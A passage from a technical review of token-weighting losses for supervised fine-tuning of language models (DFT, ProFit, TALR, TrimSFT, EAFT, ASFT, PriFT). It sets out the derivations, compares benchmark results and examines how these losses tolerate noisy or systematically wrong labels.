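The program learns the annotators' reliabilities during training, along with the model's parameters. An annotator's $\beta$ rises when the model gives that annotator's label a probability above $1/K$ and falls when the probability is lower. In effect, the program rates annotators by their agreement with the model. If most annotators share a misconception and the model learns it from them, the program will rate them as reliable and may lower the rating of the one who is right.

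Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on five multiple-choice datasets with three simulated annotators, using Flan-T5 models with 80 to 780 million parameters. It did better than plain training on the noisy labels in 152 of 162 settings, and by 5.0 points on average. In the hardest settings, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%, so 63% of the labels were wrong when each question had a single label.

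On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, the share of wrong labels exceeds the theorem's 50% limit. The largest model scored 26.3% after plain training, 76.5% with REALM and 77.8% when trained on correct labels. Knowing who wrote each label made it possible to learn from these data, probably because the pretrained model's answers already matched the reliable annotator's labels more often. The largest model's mean gain in this setting is 17.3 points with PIQA and 9.0 without it.

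The researchers also simulated systematic errors by shifting each annotator's wrong answers a fixed number of places along the list of options. The mean gain for the largest model dropped to 4.8 points. But with only two or three options, at least one annotator's shift leads back to the correct answer, which makes the plain method look better than it should. On the three datasets with more options, the mean gain fell only from 7.4 to 6.9 points. Because the annotators had different shifts, the experiment doesn't test mistakes that they all share.

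Labels from real crowd workers provide better evidence. On three datasets with annotators of mixed quality, REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. The training pools were built from the most and least accurate workers, who differed more in accuracy than annotators on most projects would. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

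REALM needs a fixed set of labels because its guessing term is $1/K$, and open-ended responses have no such set. It also estimates reliability poorly when there are only two options. On PIQA, it gave a reliability of 0.28 to the annotator who was right 90% of the time. The largest model tested is small by current standards, and a stronger model might resist some of the errors without REALM. The method is also of little use when a single language model has written all the responses, because there are no other annotators to compare it with.

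### Why consistent errors defeat robust losses

Mistakes in text are not spread evenly over the vocabulary. Someone who gets the capital of France wrong writes the name of another city, often the same one that others write. The limit for uniform noise therefore does not apply. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that limit is 99.997%, which would make almost any dataset safe.

Lin and Ie derive what a model learns when the same context occurs with several different targets. If target $k$ makes up a share $f_k$ of the examples, and the model is flexible enough to give any prediction, generalised cross-entropy is lowest when

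$$p_k \propto f_k^{\,1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Cross-entropy is the case $\alpha = 0$, and it reproduces the shares. Larger values of $\alpha$ exaggerate the differences between them, and at $\alpha = 1$ the most common target gets all the probability. The table shows the final probability of "Paris" that the formula gives for three invented datasets.

| $\alpha$ | 60% Paris, 40% Lyon | 40% Paris, 60% Lyon | 40% Paris, 60 other cities at 1% each |
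|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two columns, 60% of the answers are wrong. A tolerant loss removes nearly all of the errors when they are scattered, but when they agree, it removes the correct answer and gives a worse result than cross-entropy. The formula contains only frequencies, so a common wrong answer has the same effect as a common correct one.

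A pretrained model's knowledge can delay this outcome. Suppose the base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and "Lyon" 0.01, and 60% of the training answers say "Lyon". The average push on the score of "Lyon" is 0.59 with cross-entropy, but $(0.6-0.4) \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 0.002, with $1-p$. A short training run might therefore leave the right answer in place, although the push is still upward and grows as "Lyon" becomes more probable. If the majority were correct and the base model wrong, as with Gitega, the same delay would keep the model from learning the new capital.

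Even with correct data, no model can give every target token a probability of 1, because a response may have several equally valid openings. The clean risk is then above zero, so the guarantee for non-uniform errors no longer applies. With enough training, the loss $1-p$ would also push the model toward the most common wording and suppress the others.

A low overall error rate offers limited reassurance, because tolerance depends on the majority label in each context. A language model that writes training data may be right on 95% of questions and still give the same wrong answer to nearly every question on one subject. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) finds that classifiers withstand uniform and class-dependent errors up to a tipping point, but lose significant accuracy even at low noise levels when the errors are concentrated on particular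 inputs. Methods designed to counter label noise generally failed on these concentrated errors too.

Krestnikov trained small models with cross-entropy on mathematical solutions and varied the share that followed a consistent false rule. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when that share was 60%, and in 90% of pairs when it was 80%. A loss that concentrates more probability on the majority answer would strengthen this preference.

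## Can a model's own probabilities tell it which tokens to discount?

The loss $1-p$, known as Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), has become a common starting point for attempts to improve on cross-entropy in SFT. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached it through reinforcement learning rather than the theory of noisy labels. They wanted models that do better on new problems, and tolerance of bad data was at most a side benefit.

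### From policy gradient to a one-line loss

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a program gives each one a reward $r$. Training then follows the policy gradient, which raises the probability of responses in proportion to their rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\, \big].$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for the whole response $y$, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ is the average over responses sampled from the model.

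SFT involves no such sampling. It moves the parameters along $\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the response in the training set. Wu and colleagues rewrite this as a policy gradient by imagining a reward of 1 for a response that matches $y^*$ exactly and 0 for any other. The model would write $y^*$ only with probability $\pi(y^* \mid x)$, so one has to divide by that probability to recover the SFT gradient:

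$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

On this reading, SFT is reinforcement learning with a hidden factor of $1/\pi$, which makes a match count for more the less likely the model was to produce it. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for unstable training and poor generalisation, and they cancel it by multiplying by $\pi$. They do this for each token separately. With $p_t$ for the probability of the target token at position $t$, the DFT loss is

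$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\, \log p_t.$$

The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. In a training program, the change takes one line. Since the gradient of $\log p_t$ is $\nabla p_t / p_t$, the weight cancels the division:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t p_t\, \frac{\nabla p_t}{p_t} = -\sum_t \nabla p_t.$$

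DFT therefore updates the parameters exactly as if it were maximising the target tokens' probabilities, whereas SFT maximises their logarithms. DFT's objective is equivalent to generalised cross-entropy with $\alpha = 1$, and the push on the target's score is again $p(1-p)$.

The derivation is less convincing as an explanation of why the method works. The factor $1/\pi$ multiplies an event of probability $\pi$, so the two cancel, and SFT never samples from the model. The gradient on a target token's score also never exceeds 1 in magnitude under SFT. DFT shifts the emphasis from tokens with a probability near zero to those near 0.5.

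The argument also applies to whole responses, but weighting a response by its total probability fails. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion, and a weight that small effectively stops training. When Wu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the average test score was 15.8, about the same as before training. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.2, and weighting each token by its own probability gave 31.6.

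### What the experiments show about noise

For the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a large public collection of mathematics problems. Each model then answered every question in five mathematics tests 16 times. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
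| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT's lead over SFT is more than 13 points for both Qwen models but only 1.4 for the smaller LLaMA. The three models built for mathematics gain most, as expected of a loss that relies on what the model already predicts. SFT lowered scores on some hard tests where DFT did not. For instance, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9 on OlympiadBench before fine-tuning, 12.6 after SFT and 27.1 after DFT.

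The experiment shows better generalisation from an ordinary training set with no added noise, so by itself it does not measure tolerance of wrong answers. Wu and colleagues mention learning from noisy data only in an appendix, as an intuitive explanation.

Two other experiments in the paper make it unlikely that DFT's lead over plain fine-tuning (SFT) comes mainly from discounting wrong answers. The first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 45,000 problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, after a checking program had removed solutions with wrong answers. SFT scored 29.2 and DFT 38.2. The second used solutions the model had written itself, keeping about 140,000 that had the right answer. SFT scored 24.0 and DFT 35.4. DFT therefore led by 9 to 11 points on data with almost no wrong answers to discount.

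The DeepSeek-R1 result is also relevant to data curation. Better solutions raised the SFT score from 18.0 to 29.2, almost as much as the new loss had raised it on the original data, and combining the two gave the highest score. However, training on the better data lasted three epochs instead of one, so the data may not account for the whole gain.

Part of DFT's gain probably comes from concentrating the model's probability on fewer tokens. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same kind of data and found that after DFT the model gave a large share of its tokens a probability close to 1. Over three training runs, its average accuracy was 36.3, against 23.3 for SFT. But it solved 55.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, no better than the 55.3% after SFT and below the 64.1% before fine-tuning. DFT made the model more reliable on problems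 it could already solve but did not increase the number it could solve.

These results depend partly on how the models were tested. Both groups drew each token in proportion to its probability, so a model that spreads its probability over many tokens will sometimes pick a bad one in a long solution. Sampling that favours likely tokens might give an SFT model some of the same benefit without changing the loss. A rerun in *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that testing matters. Its DFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 64.4 on the MATH test, close to the 64.9 that Wu and colleagues report on a 500-problem subset. But its SFT version scored 60.7, compared with 43.8 for Wu and colleagues. The untrained model also scored 46.5 instead of 31.7, so the testing procedure must account for some of the difference.

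### Other ways to set the weight

Several later methods also weight tokens by the model's own predictions but use different rules. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a target token fully if its probability is above a threshold and ignores it otherwise. The aim is to stop SFT from penalising valid paraphrases of the one wording in the training set.

Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, is meant to preserve a model's general abilities during training on a specialised subject. The weight, as *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, is

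$$w = \max\big(p^{1/\tau},\ 0.01\big).$$

The floor of 0.01 keeps very unlikely tokens from dropping out of training altogether. The temperature $\tau$ is the median of each response's average loss per token, taken across the current batch. When the whole batch is hard for the model, $\tau$ is large and the discount is milder.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ASFT), keep DFT's weights and add a penalty for moving away from the base model. They argue that DFT's weights drift during training because they come from the model being trained. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a small constant $\lambda$. If the base model gives a token probability $b$ and the current model gives it $p$, the penalty pushes that token's score by $\lambda(b-p)$.

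With their $\lambda$ of 0.05, the anchor only lightly restrains any single token. Suppose the pair that names Lyon as the capital of France were the only example for that question, with $b = 0.01$. The two pushes, $p(1-p)$ and $0.05(0.01-p)$, would cancel only when the probability of "Lyon" reached 0.95. The anchor limits how far the model moves overall but does little to stop a particular error that nothing else in the data contradicts.

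TrimSFT, by Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, discounts both extremes. It uses the gap $\Delta$ between the target's score and the highest score of any other token, and the weight follows a bell curve:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta - 1.5)^2}{2 \times 0.8^2}\right).$$

The curve peaks where the target is about 4.5 times as likely as the most likely alternative. Jia and colleagues want to train the model less on tokens it has already mastered and on those that seem too hard for it.

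Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) instead uses entropy, which measures how widely a prediction is spread. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call a target a "confident conflict" when both its probability and the entropy are low, meaning that the model confidently predicts something else. One of their examples is a picture caption that says "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball". They set the weight to the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens divided by the maximum possible entropy, $\ln 20$, so an unlikely target keeps most of its weight when the prediction is uncertain.

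The next table applies the rules to two invented predictions. The first is the earlier example, with "Paris" at 0.90, "Lyon" at 0.01 and now 18 other words at 0.005 each. The second has 20 words at 0.05 each. The table uses a threshold of 0.1 for ProFit and a $\tau$ of 0.5 for TALR.

| Method | Weight of "Lyon" | Weight of "Paris" | Weight of one of 20 equally likely words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
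| DFT, ASFT (without the anchor) | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| ProFit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| TALR | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| TrimSFT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| EAFT | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

EAFT gives "Lyon" and "Paris" the same weight, because entropy depends on the model's prediction and not on the target. "Lyon" still gets a push of about 0.2, about twenty times as large as under DFT. EAFT is therefore the weakest of the new rules at protecting against a target that contradicts a confident prediction. Its advantage is in what the model can learn where its predictions are unsure.

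### How the rules compare

For mathematics with specialised models, most of the benefit seems to come from discounting unlikely tokens, and the exact rule matters less. Jia and colleagues trained six models on 20,000 NuminaMath examples. TrimSFT had the highest average on five of them, but its lead over DFT was usually small. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TrimSFT averaged 31.8, DFT 29.3 and SFT 15.5. Focal loss, which gives unlikely tokens more weight, lowered the same model's average from 14.6 to 3.3. A version of TrimSFT that discounted only the easy tokens did worse than SFT, while one that discounted only the hard tokens fell behind mainly on the most difficult problems.

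Wang and colleagues compared several of the rules on one setup. Models trained with TALR and ASFT averaged 36.6 and 36.0, almost the same as with DFT, but solved more of the problems at least once (58.7% and 62.2%). EAFT averaged 22.8, about the same as SFT.

Results with other models and data are much less uniform. The table gives average scores from three groups. Li and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

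| Experiment | SFT | DFT | ProFit | TALR | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base, reasoning and instructions | 41.4 | 50.3 | 52.3 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning and instructions | 26.7 | 22.4 | 27.0 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, programming | 30.2 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 31.1 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base, programming | 45.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 42.1 |
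| Diao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 69.4 | 63.5 | – | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| Diao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 66.5 | 55.3 | – | 59.5 | 65.5 |

DFT trails SFT in four of the six rows. In the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 39.7 after DFT, close to its score before training, so it had learned almost nothing from the data. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports poor results for DFT and suggests that it may benefit only from domain-specific signals.

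Diao and colleagues trained on 19,000 solutions by a much larger model, all with correct answers. SFT raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 43.8 to 66.5, so the model had a lot to learn from these data. DFT, which discounts unlikely tokens, achieved only half of that gain, while EAFT achieved nearly all of it. These figures are rough because two of the three tests have only 30 problems each. On tests of general ability, EAFT lost 1.1 points, compared with 3.2 for SFT and 4.1 for DFT.

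ASFT raised a model's medical test scores where DFT alone lowered them. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Its average on three medical tests was 31.4 before training, 33.4 after SFT, 29.2 after DFT and 42.0 after ASFT. SFT with the anchor but without DFT's weights reached only 31.0, so neither the anchor nor the weights alone account for the gain.

The method has since been used at large scale. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 744 billion parameters by ASFT, with an anchor twice as strong. The training data were curated, high-quality examples, so the loss was used in addition to curation.

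### Unlikely tokens and errors

All these rules except EAFT's treat a low probability as a reason to distrust a token. Two inspections of the discounted tokens suggest that few of them are mistakes. Wu and colleagues looked at the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT and found that most were commas or words such as "the" and "let". Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort the tokens of reference answers into core ones, which carry the reasoning, and trivial ones, which other wording could replace. Most of the tokens to which a separate model gave low probabilities were trivial.

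That is a good reason to expect less overfitting to one writer's style, but neither inspection measured how many of the tokens were wrong. A rough calculation suggests that the share is small. Suppose a typical response has 20 tokens below the cut-off, and in one response out of ten, one of those tokens is an error. Over ten responses, the loss then discards 200 tokens to remove one mistake, and some of the other 199 will be worth learning. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert scientific knowledge, declined slightly as Liu and colleagues raised the cut-off, probably because the names of rare things fell below it.

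However, many errors do not have low probability. Take the sentence "One crate holds 17 × 6 = 112 eggs, so two crates hold 224." The right product is 102, and a competent model will give "112" a low probability. But once "112" is in the context, "224" is almost certain, and DFT gives it nearly full weight. Training on "224" has some value, because 224 is twice 112. But it also trains the model to continue from an error instead of correcting it, and it may make the wrong final answer more likely in general, because all predictions share the same parameters.

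A false explanation may contain no token with a suspiciously low probability. If a misconception is spread over twelve words that each have a probability of 0.4, the passage has a probability of about 1 in 60,000, yet DFT gives each word close to the largest push it can. If the response then names the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, that option is likely too, because the preceding sentences support it. Using the probability of the whole passage would not help much, since any correct explanation of that length is one of thousands of possible wordings and so also has a low probability.

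Entropy can help identify which tokens to discount, but it isn't enough on its own. Diao and colleagues found that leaving confident conflicts out of training nearly eliminated the loss of general abilities. But their data contained only solutions with correct answers, so most of these conflicts are very unlikely to have been errors in the usual sense. When they discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the four-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6 in mathematics, compared with 69.3 for EAFT, and they conclude that the conflicts carry signals the model needs. They also acknowledge that when a base model is confidently wrong, EAFT preserves its mistakes.

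### Learning rate as a rival explanation

Discounting unlikely tokens also makes the updates smaller. If nine in ten tokens of a response have a probability of 0.9 and the rest have 0.01, the gradient on the target token's score has an average magnitude of 0.19 with SFT and 0.08 with DFT. Liu and colleagues prove, for networks that meet a technical condition, that a token's gradient over all parameters is at least proportional to $1-p$, so unlikely tokens have an outsized effect on the whole model under SFT. If DFT beats SFT at a single learning rate, the reason may therefore be only that the rate was too high for SFT.

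Scaling all the weights by the same factor is harmless in this respect because, as *InfoSFT* (2026) points out, a change in the learning rate can absorb it. Most of these experiments also used the optimiser AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels the common factor while preserving the relative weights.

The learning rate does not seem to explain DFT's advantage in mathematical accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four learning rates, the highest 20 times the lowest, and DFT beat SFT at each. Wang and colleagues rescaled the weights to average 1 within each batch, and DFT still scored 35.8 against SFT's 23.5. This rescaling does not fully equalise the updates, because DFT reduces the weight of the tokens with the largest pushes. In the example of nine likely tokens and one unlikely one, the rescaling raises DFT's average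 push only from 0.08 to 0.10.

The learning rate matters much more for claims about preserved abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Galician and measured both its progress in the language and its average change on four general tests.

| Method | Success against the untrained model in Galician (%) | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
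| SFT | 89.0 | −14.3 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 77.5 | −0.7 |
| TALR | 77.5 | −0.9 |
| DFT | 80.0 | +2.4 |

Plain SFT with a small learning rate did as well as TALR on both measures, and slightly better on both with a second model. DFT kept a small advantage, though none of the three gentler methods taught the model as much Galician as ordinary SFT. The paper that introduced TALR, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, itself reports that a smaller learning rate prevents much of the damage while keeping comparable performance on the target subject. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), larger rates could improve Llama-3.1-8B on the new task but make it lose much of its earlier ability. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), cutting the rate to a quarter of its usual value or less moderately improved SFT models even before any further training.

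Some of the gains credited to new losses look like the same effect. Liu and colleagues' 11-point gain from ProFit on Qwen3-4B-Base comes almost entirely from two of five tests, GSM8K and IFEval. SFT had lowered the base model's score on both, from 82.5 to 55.4 on GSM8K. A gentler SFT run might have avoided much of that loss. Measuring how much of the gain comes from the token weights would require tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

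## When does discounting unlikely tokens stop a model from learning?

DFT gives unlikely tokens a low weight, so it may neglect the examples that carry new behaviour, as *InfoSFT* warns. How often this happens should depend on what the base model already knows. Li and colleagues tested that idea in *Beyond Log Likelihood* with eight models and 27 benchmarks, mainly comparing cross-entropy with the loss $-p$, which DFT also optimises.

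### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Li and colleagues measured prior knowledge as the average probability that each base model gave to the target tokens before fine-tuning. The average was 0.76 to 0.81 for worked solutions in mathematics, 0.50 to 0.59 for medical reasoning, and 0.01 to 0.07 for figfont puzzles. A figfont puzzle shows a word in large letters drawn with keyboard characters, and the model has to name the word. These puzzles are probably absent from pretraining data, whereas about a quarter of Llama 3's pretraining tokens relate to mathematics.

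The researchers trained models for one epoch on 67,000 mathematical solutions, 23,000 medical examples or 40,000 puzzles. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and ten medical tests, and the percentage of puzzles answered exactly.

| Task | Model | Untrained | Cross-entropy | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
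| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.5 | 38.0 | 36.3 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.6 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
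| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

In mathematics, cross-entropy did about as well as $-p$ once it ignored tokens with a probability below 0.2, bringing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 38.2. The exact shape of the loss therefore seems to matter less than removing the unlikely tokens. In medicine the averages are close, although individual tests differ by ten points or more in both directions. Li and colleagues conclude that a new loss is unlikely to help much on tasks like these, and that better data curation is more promising.

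Three of the four models hardly learned the puzzles with either loss, so the evidence from this task comes from Qwen2.5-7B. A second measure rates how closely the answer's spelling matches the correct word, from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.9 before training, 82.5 after cross-entropy and 10.2 after $-p$, so training with $-p$ was worse than not training. This may be because $-p$ moves probability toward the most common target in each context. A model that can't yet read the pictures may then learn to give much the same letters for all of them.

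On the puzzles, cross-entropy even gave the target tokens of the training data a higher average probability than $-p$ did, although only $-p$ maximises that average directly. With $-p$, the model learns too slowly from tokens with low probability to reach that maximum. Li and colleagues also tried intermediate losses from the generalised cross-entropy family. On the puzzles, the best exponent $\alpha$ was 0.1, the smallest they tried, and results got worse quickly as $\alpha$ approached 1. In mathematics, accuracy rose until $\alpha$ was about 1 and then stayed level up to 10.

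Less artificial tasks gave the same pattern. In programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 77.8 with $-p$ and 74.7 with cross-entropy. Li and colleagues trained two models on instructions in seven languages they knew poorly, including Nepali, Yoruba and Zulu. Cross-entropy beat $-p$ in every language with both models, averaging 16.1 against 11.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 16.2 against 13.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. In Telugu, LLaMA's score fell from 5.0 to 2.5 with $-p$ and rose to 13.3 with cross-entropy.

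Average probability is an imperfect measure of knowledge. LLaMA-3.1-8B counts as strong in mathematics by this measure, although it solved under 1% of the test problems before fine-tuning. A high average shows that the model can predict the text of a solution, which includes copied numbers and stock phrases, but the model may still be unable to solve the problem. Li and colleagues themselves warn that probability and ability can diverge, for instance when a model assigns high probability to a false statement.

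### General instruction tuning

Which loss worked better also depended on model size in general instruction tuning. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 140,000 pairs from two public datasets and compared the two losses by length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. The model trained with $-p$ won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the choice of instructions alone would rarely change these figures by more than about 3.5 points.

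However, the models differed in learning rate and batch size as well as in size, and the learning rate was 50 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest. A separate comparison in mathematics, where the learning rate varied only fivefold, supports the role of size, since the advantage of $-p$ grew steadily from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The instruction data were of high quality, so the AlpacaEval result provides little evidence about tolerance of errors.

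### The least likely tenth of the tokens

Li and colleagues traced most of cross-entropy's disadvantage in mathematics to the least likely 10% of tokens. They ranked the tokens by probability under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before training, and trained on different parts of the ranking with three losses. Training only on unlikely tokens sharply lowered accuracy, while using only the most likely 10% gave the best results with every loss. They conclude that for a strong model, unlikely tokens act mainly as noise.

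Noise in this sense need not mean mistakes. The model already predicts the most likely tenth of tokens almost with certainty, so it can't learn new mathematics from them. The improvement probably comes from making the model surer of what it would have written anyway, as with DFT.

In medicine, a similar selection had the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues, who developed the PriFT method, repeated Zhu and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 medical questions. SFT on all tokens gave an average score of 33.4. Training only on the half of the tokens to which the base model assigned the highest probabilities lowered the average to 30.6, while training on the other half raised it to 35.7. The unlikely tokens evidently contained most of the useful information in this data.

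### Correct and corrupted labels

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained two models on about 5,000 questions from OpenBookQA, a four-option multiple-choice science test, first with the original labels and then with some of them corrupted.

| Model | Untrained | Clean, cross-entropy | Clean, $-p$ | Corrupted, cross-entropy | Corrupted, $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |
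| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |

The stability of $-p$ fits the theory of noisy labels, but the collapse of cross-entropy is suspicious. Li and colleagues describe the corruption as small without giving a rate, yet cross-entropy's score of 27% is close to guessing. A few scattered errors should leave the right option the most probable. In the earlier experiments on sentiment, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the score by less than four points. Either the corruption was heavier or more systematic than "small" suggests, or training was unstable.

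The result still shows that the best loss depends on the labels as well as on the model. Suppose the model would answer a share $a$ of the questions correctly, a share $b$ of the labels are correct, and the two sets of mistakes are independent. The label is right and the model wrong in $b(1-a)$ of the cases, and the model is right and the label wrong in $a(1-b)$. The first share is larger exactly when $b > a$, so when the two disagree, the label is more likely to be right if the labels are more accurate overall. With clean labels, a model that scores 82% is wrong whenever it disagrees with a label, so it can learn from every disagreement. Discounting disagreements makes sense if the model is more reliable than the data, in which case the model can learn format and style from the data but few facts.

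### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues support their account with a theorem that compares how fast two losses raise the probability of the correct token at the first instant of training. The proof assumes that each context has exactly one correct token and one label, and that training on one context doesn't affect any other. It also assumes that a strong model gives the correct token and the label a combined probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases, and that a weak model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

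With these simplifications, the probability of the correct token $c$ changes at the rate

$$w(p_y)\; p_c\; (e_c - q)\cdot(e_y - q).$$

Here $y$ is the label, $q$ is the list of the model's probabilities, and $e_c$ is a list with 1 for token $c$ and 0 for every other token. The weight $w(p_y)$ is 1 for cross-entropy and $p_y$ for $-p$. The next table applies the formula to the invented predictions for France and Burundi, with the remaining probability of 0.09 shared among 18 other words.

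| Case | Cross-entropy | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, label right ("Paris" at 0.90) | +0.0095 | +0.0085 |
| Model right, label wrong ("Lyon" at 0.01) | −0.0895 | −0.0009 |
| Model wrong, label right ("Gitega" at 0.01) | +0.0179 | +0.0002 |

Cross-entropy improves the model faster than the loss $-p$ whenever the label is right. The loss $-p$ can do better overall only by doing less damage when the label is wrong, so the strong-model half of the theorem requires the share of wrong labels to exceed a threshold, which is about 1% in the example of France. If the data has no errors, cross-entropy is better by this calculation even for a strong model. The theorem therefore supports the explanation that $-p$ helps by tolerating errors, but it can't explain why DFT also did better on solutions with checked answers.

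Looking only at the first instant of training also underestimates how much a model can learn from a correct label. Training on the correct answer "Gitega" raises its probability slowly at first, but continued training with cross-entropy could raise it from 0.01 to nearly 1.

The proof also requires that, up to a probability of 0.95, the difference between the two weights, $1-p$, be at most ten times as large for unlikely tokens as for likely ones. The paper's own example does not meet this condition, because the difference is 1 at a probability of 0 and 0.05 at 0.95, a ratio of 20. The figures in the table do not depend on this condition.

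The weak model initially gives every token the same probability, so every weight under $-p$ equals one divided by the vocabulary size. The gradients of the two losses then point in the same direction and differ only in size, and a different learning rate could remove the difference. The failure on the puzzles must therefore develop later in training, once the probabilities, and so the weights, are no longer equal.

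### Weights that reinforce themselves

Under $-p$, a token that gains probability also gains weight, so its probability rises faster. Wang and colleagues measured this effect while training LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on medical questions. They divided the tokens of 64 held-out responses into five groups according to the base model's probabilities. The groups that started with high probabilities soon came close to 1, while those that started with the lowest fell toward zero. Standard SFT had the same effect, but more weakly.

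PriFT avoids the feedback by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the base model. Its PriFT-prob version weights each target token by the probability $b$ that the frozen model gives it, so the push is $b(1-p)$ instead of $p(1-p)$. One can compute all the weights before training and store one number per token.

PriFT-mass adds up the base model's probabilities for all tokens no more likely than the target, and trains on the target only if the sum is at least 0.5. "Lyon" gets a sum of 0.10, so training skips it. If 20 words are equally likely, each gets a sum of 1 and is kept, whereas DFT would give each a weight of only 0.05. PriFT-mass therefore keeps alternative wordings that DFT discounts, but it also skips "Gitega".

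The table compares the methods. The mathematics figures for trained models are averages of three runs, and the last row gives results for training on 100,000 examples.

| Task and model | Untrained | SFT | DFT | PriFT-prob | PriFT-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.0 | 23.3 | 36.3 | 39.2 | 39.8 |
| Mathematics, solved at least once in 16 attempts, same model | 64.1 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
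| Programming, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 51.8 | 43.9 | 42.2 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
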